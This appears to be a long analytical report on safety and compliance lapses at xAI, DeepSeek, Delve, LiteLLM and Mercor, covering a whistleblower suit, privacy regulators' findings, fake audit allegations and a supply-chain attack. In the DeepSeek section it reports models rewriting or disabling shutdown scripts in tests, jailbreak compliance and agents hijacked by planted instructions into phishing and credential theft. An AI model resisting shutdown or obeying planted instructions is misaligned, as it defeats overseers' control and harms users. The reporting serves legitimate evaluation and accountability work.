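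Kim presents Musk as wanting proper safety tests and Ba as ignoring him, but one of The Verge's sources blamed Musk. Both accounts could be partly right if Musk wanted tests for weapons risks but fewer limits on offensive or sexual content. Kim does say that Musk wanted xAI's models to reject anything he considered "woke". Kim also attributes Grok's praise of Hitler in July to clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias, while xAI blamed old code.

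### The legal claims

The suit has five claims. Two rest on sections 1102.5(b) and 98.6(a) of California's Labor Code, which forbid employers to retaliate against workers who report suspected lawbreaking. The other three are wrongful termination in violation of public policy, unfair competition, and breach of the duty of good faith. Kim alleges in the good-faith claim that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting.

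Kim complained to managers and does not claim to have gone to a regulator. That does not necessarily weaken his case, because section 1102.5 also covers reports to a person with authority over the employee. BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that a win for Kim could reinforce that protection. To win, he would have to show that his complaints contributed to the firing. xAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for a lawful reason.

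Kim has to prove only that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI broke the law, not that it did, but this may still be the hardest part of his case. He cites a federal ban on distributing instructions for explosives and weapons of mass destruction, but the ban applies only if the distributor knows that the recipient intends a violent crime, and a chatbot company seldom knows this about a user. He also cites a California statute on AI, but the passage he quotes states a principle against discrimination rather than a specific rule for developers. Consumer law looks like a better fit, because Kim says that xAI presented Grok as safe and unbiased, and his own study had given him reason to think otherwise.

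xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Reports in October mentioned no ruling, settlement or reply from the company in court. The existence of the suit is a matter of record. The warnings, the conversations and the reason for the firing remain allegations.

### The New York City Council hearing

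Kim repeated his main allegations before the New York City Council on 16 October 2026. The Riverdale Press' *Unable to produce answers to basic questions* (2026) reports that SpaceX's AI subsidiary had missed an earlier hearing on 5 October and sent a witness only after the council issued a subpoena. Kim said that just three of the company's 200 technical employees (1.5%) had worked on AI safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. His figure also means that xAI's technical staff was still the size of a small lab's, even though the company had thousands of employees in total.

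Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government affairs, testified under oath for the company that she was unaware of Kim's firing and his allegations. The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, afterwards told reporters that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*). Menin's accusation is not a finding, and a government affairs manager might well not know why an engineer lost his job a year earlier. It is odd, though, that Castillo Madrid had not heard of a widely reported lawsuit against her employer.

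Kang also writes that Kim testified that the company pressed him to bypass safety features. The complaint that Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed does not contain that allegation. Kang's article draws on a local broadcaster's report, so loose paraphrasing may explain the difference, but the claim needs better support before anyone relies on it.

### The company's answers

Musk has answered the former staff in public only briefly. He said xAI had parted with some people in a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. That may well explain some of the departures, but it does not address whether anyone reviewed releases. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) quotes him as writing in March that xAI "was not built right first time around", but he did not say that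 safety review was among the faults.

He replied that safety is everyone's job, a line that appears in the headline of MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). The idea is reasonable, because engineers know their own systems best and a separate safety department can encourage them to leave the problem to somebody else. But a shared duty still needs a named person who can hold back a release.

Hendrycks gave the company a better defence in July 2025, after xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report. According to Fortune (2025), he denied that xAI had done no safety testing and said it had run "dangerous capability evals", which check whether a model can help with things like weapons. He did not publish the results, but his statement still counts against the claim of "zero safety", especially because Kim names him as an ally.

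xAI also advertised for new safety staff after the image scandal, the Post reported. At the October hearing, Castillo Madrid said that her company's safety team could look into a sexualised image that Menin had made of herself with Grok. So the company says that it has such a team now, whatever was true in February.

### How much the accounts prove

The size of the safety team is the best-supported point. Two of the Post's sources said it had two or three people, and Kim said three. These counts may not be independent, because Kim worked on that team in 2025 and could have been one of the Post's sources. But xAI could easily refute the number by publishing a higher one, and it didn't answer when the Post asked.

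Some written evidence also suggests that xAI released models without the checks it had promised. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported in 2025 that company documents showed Grok Code Fast 1 violating a safety policy xAI had published the same month. Kim makes the more serious allegation that Ba misrepresented what appears to be the same model to avoid testing that EU rules required, until Musk intervened. The documents make it easier to believe that xAI rushed this release, but they do not show that anyone tried to deceive a regulator.

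The accounts agree less on what became of the safety team. One Verge source said that xAI let the team go, while Kim says that most of its members left after his firing. Dismissing the team would have been a decision about safety review, whereas the departures Kim describes may only reflect poor management.

All this testimony is subject to selection bias, because people who leave angry are more likely to talk to reporters than people who leave content. If only 5% of xAI's 200 technical employees thought the company did no safety work, that would still be ten people, and The Verge needed only two for its report. Sweeping judgements such as "zero safety" are therefore weak evidence of what most staff thought. Specific observations are less affected, since one honest witness is enough to establish that a change went live without review.

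Former staff's public statements can also leave out criticism. Field reported that xAI's shareholders were due $250 billion in new shares from the SpaceX merger, so many leavers had a financial reason to stay polite. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* notes that Ba and another co-founder, Tony Wu, posted friendly farewells. Senior staff also left OpenAI and Anthropic that week, so departures alone don't distinguish xAI from other labs.

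Kim has a more obvious stake than the others. He wants damages, and he filed three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity would hurt most. A week before he filed, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks helps to direct, had named Kim its president, so Hendrycks, his most important witness, is now his colleague. But Kim gave his name, dates and the names of people who could contradict him. If the case proceeds, his lawyers can demand the August report and the messages around the firing, and both sides can question Musk, Ba and Hendrycks under oath. Nobody can test the anonymous accounts this way, though fear of retaliation is an understandable reason for anonymity.

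### Whom SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, gives some staff more protection when they speak up. Kim was fired two weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it did not take effect until 1 January 2026, so Kim's lawyers rely on older laws.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Grok 3 was. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), such a developer may not stop a "covered employee" from disclosing information if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities endanger public health or safety, or that the developer has violated the law. Developers also may not retaliate for such disclosures, including those made to a manager, and must tell covered employees about these rights.

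The term "covered employee" includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing death or serious injury or escaping its developer's control. Kim would probably have qualified from July 2025, when he joined the safety team and began collecting data on biological weapons risks. He probably would not have qualified when he gave his first warnings, because he was in charge of research tools. His report on racial bias might have fallen outside the Act at any time, since the danger to the public has to come from a catastrophic risk.

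SB 53 would not protect most of the other people in these accounts either. The staff who labelled sexual images and the engineers who pushed changes to production would still depend on section 1102.5, which covers every employee but only when they report suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 doesn't require employees to identify a broken law, which is the hard part of Kim's case, but it covers only people whose job is safety. At a lab with three such people, it may protect only those three. An engineer at a company where safety is everyone's job would have to persuade a court that they qualified.

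## DeepSeek: user data and safety testing at a lean lab

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, China, got into trouble over the data its chatbot collected from users, whereas Grok's failures mostly concerned what it posted in public. Regulators have older and more exact laws for data collection than for chatbot posts.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. Press reports in early 2025 put its staff at fewer than 200, so it was small by headcount when its app took off. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company had no fixed hierarchy and that anyone with an idea could use its computing cluster without approval. Zihan Wang, a former employee, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that he had plenty of computing power and freedom to experiment. These conditions are attractive for research, but they don't show who approved releases. No former employee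 appears to have publicly described DeepSeek's safety or privacy reviews.

DeepSeek took no outside funding until June 2026, when it raised more than $7 billion, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). A second round brought the total to about 156.5 billion yuan (roughly $23 billion), according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026). All the outside investors except a state AI fund put their money into partnerships that Liang controls, and received no votes, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). DeepSeek had no chief financial officer until September 2026. It can now afford to hire lawyers and testers, but its investors have little power to make it do so.

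DeepSeek released its app on 10 January 2025 and R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering, on 20 January. By 27 January the app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to *DeepSeek (chatbot)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. No company can recruit a privacy team in 17 days, but it can have basic privacy measures ready before launch.

### An open database

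In late January the security firm Wiz examined DeepSeek's systems from outside. Its researchers listed about 30 DeepSeek web addresses and found most of them harmless. They then checked ports, or numbered entry points, other than the two that ordinary web traffic uses, and found two that led to a database that required no password.

Researchers at Wiz could run commands on a DeepSeek database from a browser. They listed its tables and found one with more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. The logs contained users' conversations in plain text and secret keys that programs use to identify themselves to DeepSeek's services. Anyone who found the database had full control of it. Depending on its settings, an intruder might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server, but Wiz did not try this.

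Wiz found the database "within minutes" and reported it to DeepSeek, which closed it promptly. Wiz did not publish the exact times or establish whether anyone else had accessed the database first. Wiz sells cloud security and benefits from alarming stories, but its account is specific and DeepSeek acted on it.

DeepSeek failed at access control, the duty to limit who can reach personal data. A password and a firewall rule would have prevented the exposure, and a weekly automatic scan of its own addresses would probably have caught it. One engineer could set up all three in a day or two. DeepSeek also kept whole conversations in the same logs as its keys, a data governance problem that a password would not have solved. If it had removed the conversations from the logs, the same mistake would have exposed far less about its users.

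### Italy's questions

On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. It also asked what information DeepSeek used for training. The Garante gave the company 20 days to answer, according to its press release *AI* (2025).

DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was gone but the website still worked for people who had already registered. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. On 30 January the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to stop processing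 the data of people in Italy immediately, while the investigation continued.

The regulator found several breaches. Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful basis for each use of personal data, such as the user's consent or the need to carry out a contract, and DeepSeek's privacy policy did not state one for any of its uses. The policy was also incomplete and available only in English, so it did not give Italian users proper notice. DeepSeek had not appointed an EU representative for regulators and users to contact. It also breached its duty to cooperate with the regulator by leaving the main questions unanswered in its reply.

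The Garante also held that storing the data in China breached the GDPR's security rules. This is the weakest finding, because the Garante did not specify in its order which protection was missing. If the GDPR applies, the other findings are hard to dispute, and DeepSeek could have avoided most of the violations cheaply. For example, it could have hired a firm to act as its representative, as Thinking Machines Lab later did, and paid for a translation.

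### Transfers out of South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) opened an investigation into DeepSeek in February 2025 and announced its results on 24 April. Between 15 January and 15 February, DeepSeek had sent users' data without their consent to three companies in China and one in the United States, according to RFA's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). One recipient was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that this company received details of users' devices and networks and the prompts they had typed.

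Nam Seok, an official at the PIPC, acknowledged that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, but said that "DeepSeek failed to inform users or obtain permission", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The privacy policy that DeepSeek used at its South Korean launch did not mention the transfers and was available only in Chinese and English. DeepSeek said it had sent data to Volcano Engine to fix security weaknesses and improve the app. The PIPC judged that this did not require users' prompts, B2B News (2025) reported. Sending the prompts therefore breached a separate duty to share no more data than the purpose needs.

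DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea than it had in Italy. It admitted that it had not fully considered South Korean law and suspended new downloads in February. It stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April, according to CADE's *Privacy violations*. People who already had the app could apparently keep using it, so their prompts may have kept reaching Volcano Engine for almost eight weeks after the suspension.

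The PIPC told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already sent, publish a policy in Korean and appoint a local representative. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* calls this an order, but most reports describe it as a recommendation. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* records that the regulator closed the case on 27 November 2025 with a finding that covered DeepSeek's corrections.

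### Safety tests of the 2025 models

DeepSeek published its first safety evaluation in September 2025, eight months after releasing R1, alongside the DeepSeek-AI Team's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The team tested R1 on public and in-house sets of harmful questions, in many languages, and against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It rated R1's safety as moderate without the company's external filters, about the same as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with them.

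The team also found that downloadable models, including R1, were especially vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*. The team advised developers who build on such models to add "comparable risk control measures", tech360.tv reported. The advice is sensible, but it leaves part of the safety review to whoever downloads the model, which may be a company much smaller than DeepSeek.

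The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published harsher results the same month. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared R1, an updated R1 and DeepSeek's V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, the updated R1, which CAISI described as DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

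CAISI is not a neutral judge, since it is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". But DeepSeek had conceded in its own paper that R1 was easy to jailbreak, so the direction of the finding is not in doubt. The American models tested included gpt-oss, which is also free to download, so open release probably does not fully explain the gap.

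CAISI's next evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), covers capability and cost and contains much less about safety. It puts the model about eight months behind the best American ones. It also gives a reason for caution about DeepSeek's self-reported results. V4 Pro looked roughly equal to two-month-old models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but performed like an eight-month-old model on CAISI's set, which included private tests.

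### Outside testers and a release policy

DeepSeek has since paid for an outside test and published its rules for releasing models. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, designed and ran the test, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the model less capable than the strongest downloadable models in every dangerous area tested, including cyberattacks and biological risks. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale.

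In tests where V4 Pro faced being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. These guardrails are filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers, and they do not come with the downloaded model. Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, got a similar result with V4.1 Flash. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), that model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Concordia AI cautions that V4 Pro often seemed to recognise shutdown tests as tests, so the 40% figure is not a forecast of real behaviour.

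Concordia AI published its assessment on 26 November. If the "0813" in the model's name is its release date, as the naming of V4.1 Flash-1017 suggests, the results came 15 weeks after the release, too late to affect the decision to release the model. They could still inform users and the development of the next model.

A week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that does create a release gate. It will rate each new model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

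| Tier | How the model compares in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest downloadable model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest downloadable model, but behind the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, plus a written case that risks are safely below the red lines |

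The new committee must have at least seven members, drawn from teams such as security, legal, product and management, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the people who test a model must be independent of those who release it, and that DeepSeek will test downloadable models without guardrails. Approval to run a model on DeepSeek's website no longer covers releasing its weights. DeepSeek had published far less before, and the policy is a serious commitment for a lab that may still be fairly small.

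The policy's main weakness is that L1 depends on what competitors have released. Each time another lab publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can release a more dangerous one without asking the committee. Based on Concordia AI's findings, V4 Pro 0813 would apparently have rated L1 in every area, so its tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts would not have triggered the committee's review. The policy also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis for L3 models. Nobody yet knows how the committee will treat a model that Liang wants to release.

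### Too few people, or a different regulator?

DeepSeek may have this record because it had too few people for its growth, or because it concentrated on what Chinese regulators ask for, which differs from what officials in Rome, Seoul or Washington expect.

Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek could find staff for compliance work in China. China requires AI services that might influence public opinion to register with the authorities, and about 2,353 firms had registered 3,739 tools by April 2025, according to MEXC. Android Headlines' *DeepSeek will now label all AI* reported that DeepSeek began labelling AI-generated content when Chinese rules required it. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. This may partly reflect training data, but one would also expect it of a company that takes censorship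 rules seriously.

The trouble with this explanation is that China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, contains many of the duties that DeepSeek neglected abroad:

| DeepSeek's failure | Duty | Does Chinese law have a similar duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Database without a password | Access control | Yes |
| No legal ground given for each use of data | Lawful basis | Yes, though the list of grounds differs |
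| Policy in languages many users could not read | Understandable notice | Partly: it requires clear language but not translation |
| Undisclosed transfers to other companies | Disclosure and consent | Yes, with lighter rules for contractors |
| No representative in the EU or South Korea | Local contact | Only for foreign companies that serve people in China |

So DeepSeek can't have thought that privacy law existed only abroad. It may still have expected that no Chinese official would check how it treated Italians, but there is no direct evidence of this. An expectation of lax enforcement explains the open database worst, because the database endangered DeepSeek's own keys as well as its users. A shortage of security staff is a much more likely cause.

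Fast growth does not explain everything either, because the English-only policy, the missing representative and the undisclosed transfers were all faults before the app topped any chart. They suggest that the lab was short of specialists and that nobody had the job of checking foreign law before launch.

In March 2023 the Garante blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT over some of the same faults, including inadequate notice and no lawful basis for training on personal data. OpenAI then had a few hundred employees and an app that had grown just as suddenly, but its home regulators were American, so these failures can occur without a Chinese regulator. The companies differed more in how they responded. OpenAI made changes and restored its service in Italy within about a month. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer the Garante and replied after one, denying that the law applied. A company might send such a reply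 because it had no European lawyer or because it had decided Italy was not worth the trouble.

DeepSeek's home regulator better explains its silence on safety. According to Digitimes, the South China Morning Post reported that the company had privately completed an evaluation of severe risks. Digitimes also cites experts who say that Beijing's wariness about AI leads Chinese firms to keep such findings to themselves. If the report is right, DeepSeek had the staff to run the tests and chose not to publish them. However, the report relies on unnamed sources and does not give the evaluation's date or scope, so it does not establish that DeepSeek finished the tests before a release.

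Most of DeepSeek's data failures probably came from a lack of specialists, and much of its secrecy about safety probably came from operating in China. Its improvement in 2026 doesn't help separate the two causes, because its money and the outside pressure on it grew at the same time.

A count of DeepSeek's legal, privacy and security staff in January 2025 would be better evidence. It would also help to compare the privacy notices that DeepSeek gave its Chinese and foreign users. A fuller notice for Chinese users would point to the regulator, while an equally poor one would point to staffing. If large Chinese developers meet foreign privacy rules and publish safety results under the same government, DeepSeek's size matters more than its location. Some of the staffing figures may soon be public. 刘 reports market talk that DeepSeek plans to file for a Shanghai listing around the end of 2026,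 and Chinese prospectuses normally break down a company's employees by function.

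## Delve, LiteLLM and Mercor: compliance bought from outside

DeepSeek could have avoided several of its privacy violations by paying outside specialists. Many small AI companies buy compliance this way, especially for security, because nobody on their staff has time for it. In March 2026 a former client accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance, of faking it. Within two weeks, attackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM, a popular AI tool. Mercor, which supplies training data to the largest labs, had also confirmed a breach by then.

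### Why small firms buy it

The pressure on startups to prove their security comes mostly from customers. A bank that sends data to a small supplier can't easily inspect the supplier's systems, so it asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's security controls. Some customers ask for a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Neither is legally required, but a startup without one may lose its largest deals.

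According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, the process normally takes six to twelve months, but Delve promised the same result in days. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), written under a pseudonym by a former client who compared notes with others, describes the sales pitch. Delve said the work would take ten hours instead of hundreds, and cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 when the client seemed ready to choose a competitor. The lower price also included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems. Even if everything else was free, that is only $30 an hour for the test. DeepDelver says Delve supplied an automated scan instead, and admits overlooking many red flags to "get the job done quickly".

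### How a SOC 2 report works

The company starts by writing down its controls, following criteria set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. A control is a specific measure, such as requiring a second engineer to approve every change to live code. The company then operates its controls and keeps evidence that it did. A Type I report covers only whether the controls are well designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, which was three months for Delve's clients.

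An independent auditor then designs tests of the controls. For the approval rule, the auditor might take a list of every change made in the period, choose 25 at random and ask for the record of each approval. If one change in ten had skipped approval, the chance of finding at least one of them would be

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

If only one change in a hundred had skipped it, the chance would fall to about 22%. Audits are therefore much better at finding frequent lapses than rare ones. An audit would probably miss a single unapproved edit, like the one xAI blamed on a new employee in February 2025.

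Each part of the report has an author, and software can do much more for some parts than for others:

| Part of the report | Who must write it | How far software can help |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on the controls | The auditor | Very little |
| Signed assertion that the report is accurate | The company | It can supply a template |
| Description of the company's systems | The company | It can produce a draft for staff to correct |
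| List of controls | The company, often with an adviser | It can suggest a standard list |
| Tests of the controls, with results | The auditor | It can collect the evidence for the auditor to test |

Automation is most useful for collecting evidence. A program can check every hour whether each of a company's databases requires a password, which is better evidence than one screenshot a year. It can also remind staff to finish their training. But software cannot make a board meet, and someone who did not set up the controls still has to judge whether they suit the business.

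### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The startup programme Y Combinator accepted the company, and investors valued it at $300 million. In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of clients to say that Delve had left a spreadsheet of their audit reports open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik blamed human error for the open spreadsheet and assured clients that their reports were valid.

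DeepDelver's analysis of the leaked documents, online by 19 March 2026, accuses Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and passing them to audit firms that signed without checking. Some of the leaked drafts already contained the auditor's verdict, the tests and the results, although the clients had not yet described their companies or signed anything.

DeepDelver searched 494 SOC 2 reports and found that particular sentences, some ungrammatical, appeared in 492 or 493 of them. The most widely repeated claim in the affair, that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical, as Corporate Compliance Insights puts it, is broader than that finding. Delve replies that shared wording is normal because its clients adopt a standard set of controls. That could explain much of the overlap, but not identical test results.

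All 259 Type II reports in the leak had the same four results stating that the auditor could not test a control. One was that the auditor could not check whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. If each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers in three months, which is generous for startups, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be about one in 700 billion. Another result was listed under a control requiring cyber insurance, but was about whether there had been any incidents. An auditor who had tested that control would have asked to see the insurance policy.

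These results almost certainly came from a template. It is less clear what the auditors did with it. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company gives clients a draft, and that licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. In a December email, Kaushik also called the leaked reports drafts. Comparing the drafts with the signed versions would do much to settle this. But even if the auditors did check everything, giving them a draft with the results filled in is bad practice, because signing it takes much less effort than finding a fault.

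DeepDelver also reports that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that it recorded training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither. Delve says the minutes were templates for clients to edit. It has not specifically answered the claim about employees, which is more serious because templates would not explain those records. DeepDelver has a motive to blame Delve, since it admits adopting policies that the company knew to be false and keeping quiet when customers received false answers. But people rarely invent such admissions.

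In Delve's next, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered free new audits and penetration tests, dropped some audit firms and stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work. Kaushik also said that an attacker had become a client under false pretences, stolen the spreadsheet and used it for a smear campaign. That may be true, but how someone obtained the reports doesn't affect whether the auditors did their job.

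Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that several clients, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced moves to rival platforms. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. A startup that relied on Delve's word when it told customers it met European privacy law would still face fines of up to 4% of global annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

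### Malicious code in LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program call more than 100 AI models in the same way. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports nearly 95 million downloads a month. Most developers get it from PyPI, the public repository for Python software.

LiteLLM's founders explained the attack in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The automated system that built and published LiteLLM also ran Trivy, a tool that scans software for security holes. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM had not pinned it to a fixed version that somebody had checked. The scan and the publishing steps shared an environment that held permanent passwords for releasing new versions of LiteLLM, so the compromised scanner could read the passwords and send them to the attackers.

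The attack seems to have started with Trivy, a security scanner (Willison, 2026). Pinning Trivy to a clean version would have kept the malicious one out, and running the scan in a separate environment would have kept the publishing passwords out of its reach. Passwords that expired after each release would at least have given the attackers much less time to use them. Each of these measures would have taken little effort.

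On 24 March at 10:39 UTC the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, and another soon afterwards. They bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, much as an xAI employee had bypassed code review in May 2025. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched each infected computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

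PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. In *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the research company FutureSearch says it was the first to report the problem to PyPI. At LiteLLM's average download rate, developers and their automated systems would have downloaded it about 88,000 times in that time. Many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions, so the number of infected computers was probably much lower. Developers who had pinned an earlier version or used LiteLLM's official packaged image were safe.

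LiteLLM replaced its passwords, paused releases and brought in Mandiant, Google's security firm, to investigate. By 30 March it had published a clean version through a rebuilt release system with separate environments. The founders advertised for a security engineer and another engineer to maintain the release system. LiteLLM may already have had people in those roles, but the advertisements suggest it had too few for software that so many other companies depended on.

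### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025 (Nolan, 2026). It was the first organisation to confirm publicly that it was a victim of the wider hacking campaign (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM.

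The company has confirmed much less about what it lost. Lapsus$, an extortion gang with an incentive to exaggerate, claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor said outside experts were investigating, but did not answer questions about the claims from Nolan or from Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

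Mercor's customers worried about their own secrets and the contractors' personal data. A lab's instructions to the experts who write its training data can reveal which skills it wants in its next model and how it plans to teach them. Because Mercor worked for several rival labs, one breach could expose all of them. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI kept working with Mercor but investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said its users' data was unaffected, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. Anthropic also investigated. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports a class action affecting more than 40,000 people.

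Investors were more forgiving. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July Mercor was in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion. If a company can lose a customer like Meta and still double in value within months, fear of a breach may not persuade its founders to hire more security staff.

### How the events are linked

The link between LiteLLM and Mercor rests on Mercor's own statement, and the steps in between are uncertain. Security researchers attribute the malicious code to a group called TeamPCP, but Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data. The two groups may have been working together, as TeamPCP had said it wanted partners to extort its victims. Most likely, the code stole a Mercor credential and somebody used it to copy the data, but nobody has published evidence of that.

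Delve's connection to the other two events is much weaker. DeepDelver's article and the attack on LiteLLM came within a week of each other, and both raised doubts about security at AI startups. But Dholakia and Jaff blame the shared environment, the permanent passwords and the unpinned scanner, and mention neither Delve nor any certificate. Even if LiteLLM had bought its compliance through Delve, a false certificate could have contributed to the attack only if an honest audit would have found the faults and led LiteLLM to fix them.

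An honest audit might not have done so. A careful auditor might well have objected to the permanent passwords, since access to sensitive systems is a standard subject of SOC 2. But auditors mostly test the controls on the company's list, and few small companies would have listed a rule about pinning the version of their security scanner. Many of LiteLLM's users might also never have seen the result, because companies ask for certificates when they sign contracts, and downloading a free library doesn't require one.

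### What a certificate proves

A genuine Type II report is good evidence that a company operated the controls on its list during the months of the audit. It is weaker evidence about the company's suppliers and about what happened after the audit ended. Its value also depends on customers reading it. Oliver complains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2 has become a "checkbox exercise", and DeepDelver's experience partly supports this. Quite a few large customers accepted the report unread, but others asked for the penetration test and risk assessment behind it, and the company lost several deals because it had nothing honest to show them.

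Compliance certificates are more common than documents about how AI products behave. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information about 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. It found no documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, for five agents and no safety framework documentation for ten. Four of the five Chinese agents lacked both kinds of document, though their developers may have them without publishing them. Of the other 25 agents, one lacked a documented compliance standard and six lacked safety framework documentation.

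The gap is wider for test results. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found documented outside testing for only three. Most of these products come from large or highly valued companies, so small labs are not alone in putting certificates ahead of test results. The count of certificates also relies on what developers say they have, and doesn't establish that the audits were sound. One of the 30 agents comes from Browser Use, whose SOC 2 report DeepDelver shows among the leaked documents. That doesn't prove the final report was flawed, but a reader of the Index could not tell whether it was.

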